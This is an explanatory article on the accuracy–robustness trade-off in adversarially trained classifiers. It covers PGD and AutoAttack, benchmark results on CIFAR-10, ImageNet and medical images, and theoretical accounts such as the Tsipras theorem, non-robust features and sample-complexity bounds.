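# Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and whether causal or disentangled representations reduce the loss

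## What are adversarial training and the accuracy trade-off?

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning models harder to fool. At each training step, an attack slightly changes the example in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the changed example. Models trained this way withstand small malicious changes far better than ordinary models, but they tend to make more mistakes on unaltered data. Researchers call this the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

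### One image and one small change

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker who can raise or lower each number by at most 8 can usually make an ordinary classifier mislabel a picture of a frog, even though a person would still see a frog, perhaps a little grainy.

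Small changes to an input can fool a network mostly because their effects on the loss add up. Let $\delta$ be the change and $\ell$ the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss along the $i$-th input value. Each term is small, but the attacker chooses the sign of every $\delta_i$ so that all 3,072 terms increase the loss. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes a typical result on photographs of faces. An undefended network had a test accuracy of 95.8%, but it got none of 1,024 images right when the attack could change each value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

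That limit is the attack budget, written $\epsilon$. It is only meaningful with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8 levels out of 255 is an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, while the usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so accuracies under the two budgets are not comparable.

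### Training on the worst case

The idea goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who in 2014 trained on examples made with a single gradient step. Madry and colleagues moved to a stronger attack with many steps in 2017, as Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, recount. The standard form is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

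$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, and $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. The inner maximisation finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. Ordinary training is the special case in which $\epsilon$ is zero. Since $\delta = 0$ is within the budget, the loss on the untouched input cannot exceed the worst-case loss. But the objective does not reward a lower loss on the untouched input than on the worst one, so clean accuracy can fall.

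For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One PGD step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result back inside the budget around the original $x$. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, use a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, which are common choices. Take a pixel value of 120. The budget lets it range from 112 to 128. The attack computes the slope of the loss at that pixel, finds it positive, and raises the value to 122. After four such steps the value stands at 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the slope changes sign along the way, because the other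 pixels have moved too, the value turns round and goes down by 2. Every other pixel moves at the same time by the same rule. When the steps run out, the training procedure updates the weights on the resulting image and goes on to the next batch.

More steps make the attack stronger but slow training. In practice, a few steps are enough. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four robust classifiers for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and all four were trained with three-step PGD.

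### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack perturbs them. A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy because it may miss perturbations that would fool the model.

For this reason most researchers now report robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, one that raises the loss in general and one that pushes towards particular wrong labels. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square, uses random search instead of gradients. An example counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Testing with one attack is not enough. On the face data, a network with a defence called MID kept 88.8% accuracy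 against Square but 0% against the full set. The differences are smaller for the models that Reznik and colleagues used, where robust accuracy is 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. The second entry for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that model's unusual component reduced it to 73.10%. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, they asked outside researchers for such tailored attacks.

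### Attacking the input or the internal code

It helps to cut a model into two parts. An encoder $h$ maps the input to an internal vector $z = h(x)$, called the latent code or representation. A downstream predictor $g$ maps the code to a label. An attacker can then enter at either of two places:

$$\text{input attack: } \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \qquad \text{latent attack: } \max_{\|\eta\| \le \beta} \ell\big(g(h(x)+\eta),\, y\big)$$

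An input attack can only produce codes that the encoder assigns to some nearby image. A latent attack adds $\eta$ directly to the code, so it may reach codes that no real input would produce. Its budget $\beta$ also lacks the visual meaning of an input budget such as 8 levels out of 255. Whether $\beta = 0.1$ is small depends on how widely the codes spread. If every code were multiplied by ten and the predictor adjusted to match, the same budget would be ten times weaker. With a large enough $\beta$, training can collapse, meaning that the predictor gives nearly the same answer for every input.

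No simple formula converts $\epsilon$ to $\beta$, because a network may greatly amplify some small input changes and shrink others. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) treat this mismatch as one source of the accuracy loss. They want a model in which moving an image halfway towards its adversarial version also moves its internal code halfway towards that version's code.

### Causal, spurious and disentangled features

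Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and in its training photographs nearly every cow stands in a green pasture and nearly every camel on sand. The animal's body is a causal feature because it makes "cow" the right label. The pasture is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in these photographs without causing it and stops being useful for a photograph of a cow on a beach. A causal representation is a latent code meant to hold the body shape and leave out the pasture.

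A disentangled representation encodes separate factors of variation in separate coordinates, such as the animal in some and the background in others. Even a perfectly disentangled representation can retain every factor, so a model could still predict the label from the background coordinates. Disentangling makes the background easier to discard but does not remove it. None of these terms refers to small perturbations. A non-robust feature, by contrast, is a pattern that predicts the label but whose link to the label a small perturbation can reverse.

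### How large the loss is

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports how clean accuracy changes on a 100-class version of ImageNet when the same architecture is trained several times and only the training budget changes. A ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, reached 79.00% clean accuracy with ordinary training. At budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, its clean accuracy was 79.28%, 77.16%, 74.30% and 69.88%. The smallest budget didn't lower accuracy, and the largest lowered it by about nine points. The loss also varied by architecture. Over the same range, VGG-16, an older design, lost sixteen points and DenseNet-161 lost seven.

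*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 3.50 points at the milder $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The mean loss was 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 8.52 points on ImageNet at 4/255. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary model's accuracy for the exact one. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable of the four because all of its comparisons use the exact architecture.

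The best models do better than these averages. In April 2026, RobustBench listed an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a widely used convolutional network, at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The best robust model with the same architecture had 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy, a loss of only 2.6 points in clean accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors the robust model, which also trained on 20 million synthetic images. Without synthetic images, the same training method gave 85.31% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy on a slightly deeper network.

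The leaderboard is also out of date. Its newest entries are from 2024, and Wu and colleagues have since reported higher figures on CIFAR-10 with ViT-L/2, a large transformer that they trained on real and synthetic images. The model's clean accuracy is 95.76%, which is higher than the ordinary WideResNet's but below the 99.5% that the best ordinary classifiers reach.

ImageNet shows much the same pattern at a larger scale. The top leaderboard entry in Bunzel's comparison is a Swin-L transformer with an added component that suppresses small fluctuations in its features. The CIFAR-10 model whose score fell under a tailored attack uses the same component, so the Swin-L model's robust accuracy may be slightly overstated too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report much higher robust accuracy in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with ViT-g/14, a model of about a billion parameters trained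 on more than a billion web images. Adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, so they reduced the computation by using shrunken images and weak attacks for most of the run, followed by a short stretch at full strength.

| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.0 | RobustBench |
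| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16 | 67.73 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top leaderboard entry, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary models of matching architecture (median) | 83.12 | not reported | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top leaderboard entry, modified Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 | Bunzel |
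| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 | Wang and colleagues (2024) |

ViT-g/14 has about the same clean accuracy as a typical ordinary model several times smaller, and the best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0%. Greater scale and more data have recovered a good deal of the lost accuracy, but they also help ordinary models, so the gap at equal scale is harder to judge from these numbers.

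### A case outside image classification

*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) studies video anomaly detection, where a model scores each stretch of surveillance footage for how abnormal it looks. It reports AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random anomalous frame above a random normal one, with 0.5 as chance. On street footage from the ShanghaiTech dataset, an ordinary detector had an AUC of 0.964 on clean video. This fell to 0.020 under 1,000 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5/255, so the attack almost perfectly reversed the ranking. The adversarially trained detector scored 0.871 under the same attack, but its AUC on clean video was lower than the ordinary detector's, at 0.895.

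Nafez and colleagues then varied the training budget, this time with exact labels for every frame. Clean AUC was 0.981 with ordinary training and 0.954 at a budget of 0.5/255, but it fell to 0.681 at 1/255 and 0.634 at 2/255. They attribute the drop to unstable training on very large inputs. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, because it shows that the size of the final budget alone cannot account for the drop. When they raised the budget gradually from 0.1/255 to 2/255 during training, the detector kept a clean AUC of 0.881, despite noisier training labels.

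Measuring an accuracy gap doesn't identify its cause. Some of the gap may be unavoidable if the model is to be robust, and some may come from too little data or from training that goes wrong. It remains to ask what causes the loss and whether the choice of representation changes it. A predictor that relies on the shape of the cow might lose less accuracy than one that relies on the pasture, but only if the features that adversarial training removes are the spurious ones.

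## Would a perfectly trained robust classifier still be less accurate?

A robust classifier trained with unlimited data, enough capacity to represent any rule and an exact solution to the min-max problem could still make more mistakes on clean inputs than an ordinary classifier, because the most robust rule may not be the most accurate one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this happens for one artificial kind of data. Researchers still dispute whether photographs resemble that data.

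### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input consists of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y,\, 1)$$

The number $x_1$ is a strong feature that matches the label with probability $p$, for example 0.95. Each of the other $d$ numbers is a weak feature, which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean a small distance $\mu$ from zero, on the same side as the label.

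With 10,000 weak features and $\mu = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore gains a lot of accuracy by pooling the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06, which is $2\mu$. The attacker moves each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label, which shifts the centre of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without the attack, while one that uses only the average scores 99.87% without it and 0.13% with it.

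Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier in between. If $\delta$ is the share of clean examples that the classifier may get wrong, then for any attack budget $\epsilon \ge 2\mu$:

$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta = 0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

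### Why the limit holds

The proof considers one attack, which moves every weak feature by $2\mu$ against the label. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy under this attack, so it is enough to bound the latter. After the move, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, so the classifier cannot tell from them that an attack took place.

The classifier can detect whether the strong feature and the weak features point to the same class. Let $A$ be the probability that it predicts a different class from the one the weak features point to when the strong feature agrees with them, and let $B$ be the corresponding probability when the strong feature disagrees with them.

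On clean data the weak features point to the true label, so answering against them is an error. The strong feature agrees with them with probability $p$. Under attack the weak features point to the false label, so answering against them is correct, and the strong feature now disagrees with them with probability $p$. This gives

$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)A + pB$$

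Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $\frac{p^2}{1-p}A + pB$. Because $p$ is at least one half, $p^2/(1-p)$ is at least $1-p$, so this expression is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which proves the theorem.

The factor of 19 is the ratio of how often the two kinds of feature conflict under attack (95% of examples) to how often they conflict on clean data (5%). When they conflict, following the strong feature is correct under attack but a mistake on clean data. To keep its clean error at 1%, a classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of conflicts, so it classifies at most 19% of attacked examples correctly.

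This argument doesn't depend on the number of training examples or the form of the classifier. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the result as one about linear classifiers, but the proof holds for any function from inputs to labels. The proof does require a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attack that can reverse the weak features. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. If the attacker's budget were 0.01 instead of 0.06, the attacker could only move the average's centre from 0.03 to 0.02, and the average's sign would still be right 97.7% of the time.

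Tsipras and colleagues also worked out how training affects a linear classifier in this model. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds $\mu$ to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract at least $2\mu$. Adversarial training therefore gives the weak features no weight. Even when perfectly trained, the robust classifier reaches only 95% clean accuracy, while ordinary training exceeds 99%.

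Their experiments with real networks are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, training on attacked images alone gave 79.57% clean and 41.93% robust accuracy. When half of each batch was clean, clean accuracy rose to 84.72% and robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. The loss in clean accuracy also grew as they added training data, and on the smallest training sets adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy. This pattern is hard to explain if a shortage of data is the only cause.

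The trade-off depends on the data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives formulas for the best ordinary and the best robust classifier when each of two classes forms a round Gaussian cloud and the attack has an $\ell_2$ budget. If the classes are equally common and the budget is smaller than the distance from either centre to the midpoint, the two classifiers are identical, so robustness doesn't lower clean accuracy. If one class is more common, they differ. Suppose the clouds have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at $-1$ and $+1$ on a line, the budget is 0.5, and 90% of examples belong to the class at $+1$. The formulas give a cut-off of about $-1.1$ for the best ordinary classifier and $-2.2$ for the best robust one, and clean accuracy drops from 93.0% to 91.1%. The theorem therefore matters for photographs only if they contain something like the weak features.

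### Evidence for useful non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in photographs. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, so a useful non-robust feature is one that meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x')\Big] < 0$$

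Each weak feature in the model above meets both conditions, with a value of 0.03 on clean data and $-0.03$ under attack. The strong feature's value falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack, so it is robust.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues used an indirect test. They took a training image, such as a frog, and picked another class at random, such as "truck". They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier identified it as a truck, then stored it under that label. A person would still see a frog, so the label would look wrong. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new classifier on the relabelled images, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

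The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animals into broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. Training on the original images gave 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively. The perturbations must have carried patterns that also predict the label in unmodified photographs, because the classifier should have learned nothing useful if they were meaningless noise that happened to change one network's output.

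One objection is that the perturbations may have added visible traces of a truck to the frog images. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment addresses most of the objection. It gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so all frogs might be labeled as trucks. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then call every frog in the test set a truck. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

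Some adversarial perturbations use no such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and then built perturbations that fool one network but not copies of it trained from different random starting points. When they applied ordinary crops, flips and colour changes to these images, the attacked network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas images from a standard attack kept their false label about 95% of the time. They call the fragile kind "adversarial bugs" and found that these make up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the budget is very small. Removing useful features has to lower clean accuracy, but removing bugs need not, because a bug is a quirk of one set of weights and doesn't help to classify new images.

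In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain the relabelling result without appealing to fragile patterns in the data. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause little interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once so that together they outweigh the right one. Such a perturbation is a mixture of useful features, which would explain why a new network can learn from it. On this account, robust training lowers accuracy because it reduces the overlap, so the network can store fewer features. The loss would then come from the network's limited size, and a large enough network might avoid it.

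Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, where they could measure superposition exactly. More superposition made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and had no way to change it, so their account of the lost accuracy remains a hypothesis.

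Non-robust features can also cause errors. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on the 50,000 unaltered validation images of ImageNet. On 10.0% of the images only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3% only the robust network was, so the robust network's clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower. Removing fine detail by filtering out high spatial frequencies cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only it had got right. On the images that only the robust network had got right, a milder filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy from zero to 31.8%, which suggests that fine detail had caused some of its errors. However, two ordinary networks also disagree on some images, so the counts alone do not show how many of the ordinary network's errors on these images come from non-robust features.

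### The loss in medical images

Medical images are a useful further test because the signs of disease may be subtle and hospitals want both accuracy and robustness. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used five datasets of small medical images from MedMNIST: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

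Mouton and colleagues trained three versions of the same convolutional network for each dataset. They trained the first on the original images, the second only on perturbed images with randomly chosen labels, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, and the third with TRADES. The perturbations for the second network were limited to 4/255 and computed with 100 steps of PGD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for how far the prediction moves under attack to the ordinary loss on the clean image. All three networks started from random weights, since pretrained weights would have brought in features learned from other data, and the training settings were tuned separately for each. The reported results are balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

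The networks trained only on non-robust features did much better than chance on all five datasets. On the tissue slides their accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On the chest X-rays it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing and only two points below the robust network's 83.68%.

Suppressing non-robust features lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. It fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from nearly zero to between 57% and 74%. A perturbation budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further.

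The ranking changed when Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or altered the contrast. The ordinary network scored 24.89% on corrupted tissue slides and the robust one 45.78%. On corrupted retinal scans, they scored 27.72% and 60.90%. The robust network scored higher on every dataset except the chest X-rays. The corruptions were all artificial. None of the networks had trained on them, so ordinary data augmentation might have narrowed the difference.

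The results show that non-robust features predict the label in these images and that networks trained to ignore them are less accurate. They don't show that the whole loss is unavoidable. Adversarial training changes more than the choice of features, and part of the 2-to-12-point loss may arise because the network, trained on a finite dataset, missed robust features it could have learned. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, so they lacked much of the visible detail that a robust classifier might have used.

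### Are the classes far enough apart?

Ilyas and colleagues themselves point out that useful non-robust features don't necessarily force a trade-off. In some datasets the robust features are sufficient on their own, and ordinary training picks up non-robust ones only because they also work. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that standard image datasets are of this kind.

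They suppose that any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and they classify each input by the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, it remains less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. This classifier has 100% clean accuracy, and 100% robust accuracy against any perturbation smaller than $r$.

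Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). They used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack budget |
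|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In every row, the distance is more than twice the budget. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 0.106, over three times the usual budget of 0.031. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to these tasks, because the attack cannot make an example of one class look like an example of the other. In Tsipras and colleagues' model it can, because the budget is at least as large as the distance between the centres of the weak features, and because Gaussian noise can take any value, so the two classes overlap.

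The geometry is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose we drew 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' own model with its 10,000 weak features. With so many features, noise alone would almost certainly make even the closest two examples with opposite labels differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over sixty times the attack budget of 0.06. These data would count as extremely well separated by Yang and colleagues' measure, and some classifier would be both accurate and robust on them. Yet the theorem would still apply, so no classifier could be both on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between samples don't guarantee anything about the full distribution.

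A better reason to believe in the separation is that people still recognise a frog after a change of 8/255. If the visible content determines the label of nearly every image, then the features that survive the attack are enough to classify those images, and $p$ is close to 1.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, doubt that the classes are separate. They give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. No classifier can be certain of such an image, and the error that even the best possible classifier makes is called the Bayes error. Requiring a classifier to give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood mixes each image with those around it, which increases the overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun estimate that certified robust accuracy, the share of examples proven safe from every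 attack within the budget, cannot exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The best certified result they list is 62.84%.

The estimate of 67.49% looks too low as a limit on robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of CIFAR-10 test images right, so very few of the images can be truly ambiguous. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 also has 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack misses some perturbations that would fool the model, but it would have to miss them on about 7.5% of the test images for the model's true robust accuracy to be as low as 67.49%.

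Morris and colleagues assume unlimited data and compare the boundary that the most accurate classifier draws between two classes with the boundary that the best robust classifier draws. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, the robust boundary stays within a distance of it proportional to the budget $\epsilon$. If it has corners, the robust boundary stays within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. As the budget shrinks to zero, the boundaries converge and the loss disappears. This result requires continuously distributed data, so it does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose strong feature takes only two values.

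The guarantee is loose for images. In the smooth case, the permitted distance between the robust and accurate boundaries grows with both $\epsilon$ and the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, multiplying 3,072 dimensions by an $\epsilon$ of 0.031 gives about 95, while pixel values range from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining constant is tiny, a robust boundary could satisfy the guarantee and still be far from the accurate one.

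### Is the usual definition of robustness at fault?

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the conflict to what adversarial training asks of a model. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probability of each label for an input $x$, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the model's estimate. The usual robust error takes the worst input $x'$ within the budget and compares the model's estimate there with the true probabilities at the original $x$. Pang and colleagues propose to compare it with the true probabilities at $x'$:

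$$\text{usual: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big] \qquad \text{proposed: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a small change to a photograph hides part of an ear, so that the true probability of "cat" drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The usual error penalises a model that gives 0.7 for the changed photograph and pushes it towards 0.9. A model that gave the true probabilities everywhere would therefore not have the lowest usual error, which Pang and colleagues regard as a paradox. Under their definition, SCORE, the true probabilities are the best answer for both accuracy and robustness, so with unlimited data there is no trade-off between the two.

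Nobody can compute SCORE for real photographs, because the true probabilities are unknown. Pang and colleagues proved that if an ordinary distance replaces KL, the two errors differ by at most a constant, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Training with plain distances worked poorly, so they used the squared error. With a million synthetic images, the squared error raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.97% to 88.61%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 61%.

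Much of that gain came with a smaller weight on the robustness penalty. With squared error, clean accuracy rose from 86.64% to 88.60% when Pang and colleagues lowered the weight from 6 to 3. They say a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited data.

The new definition rejects the theorem's standard of success, under which a perturbed input must keep its original label. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, the attack makes the weak features point so strongly to the opposite class that the opposite label becomes the more probable one in more than 99% of cases. Oddly, a classifier that changes its answer is then correct under the new definition, even though the attacker wanted that change. The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears because the attack now counts as a real change of label.

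For photographs, Pang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the most probable label stays the same everywhere within the budget. Robust accuracy then keeps its usual meaning, and they can test their models with the standard AutoAttack. But this assumption by itself contradicts the theorem's premise that an attack can make one class look like the other, much as Yang and colleagues' separation does. Under the assumption, a classifier that uses the true probabilities is accurate and also robust on the usual test. The redefinition improves the training objective, but the argument that accuracy and robustness are compatible still depends on stable labels.

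That assumption is reasonable for most photographs at the usual budgets, so a perfectly trained robust classifier would probably lose little accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is less certain for the medical datasets, since nobody has shown that the robust features in a 32-pixel tissue slide are enough to identify the tissue. Tsipras and colleagues also accept that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but they argue that even then, today's networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features and lose it when robust training removes those features.

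Replacing it means learning robust features that work on new images, which current methods fail to do. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of its CIFAR-10 training images, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes one reason for such a gap. Many boundaries can separate two classes accurately, but when the attack budget is as large as the separation allows, only one is fully robust, and finding it takes training examples close to it.

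## How much of the loss comes from limited data and the training procedure?

On CIFAR-10, limited data and the training procedure probably account for most of the loss. Training on generated images recovers about two-thirds of the clean accuracy that a common network loses to adversarial training, and it also raises robust accuracy. Changes to the training objective recover much less. None of these remedies uses causal structure, so they are the baseline that a causal method has to beat.

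### Why robustness needs more examples

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, it can be hard to find from the available examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples it takes to find one for a simple kind of data. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate is about 1 or $-1$.

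Suppose the data has 10,000 dimensions, every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is 1 or $-1$, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. The learner gets a single example from the class centred at $\theta^*$ and uses it as a weight vector $w$. It assigns a new input $x$ to that class if the score $w \cdot x$ is positive. Each coordinate of $w$ has only a 58% chance of having the right sign, but the classifier combines all 10,000 and reaches a clean accuracy of 99.99%.

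An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.5 can move the score towards the wrong class by half the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 20,300. The average score is only 10,000 away from zero, so robust accuracy is almost zero. Most of the 20,300 comes from noise in $w$. This noise largely cancels out on clean inputs, but the attacker can choose each change according to the sign of its weight, so that the effects add up. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the noise shrinks, the largest shift the attacker can cause falls to about 7,500, and robust accuracy rises to about 99.5%.

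Schmidt and colleagues proved that this need for data doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. When the noise is strong but one example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, the number of examples $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$. At a fixed budget, the requirement therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. A few noisy examples leave every coordinate of the centre uncertain, so the best estimate of each one is small. An attacker who shifts inputs by that estimate makes the two classes look alike to anyone who has seen only those examples.

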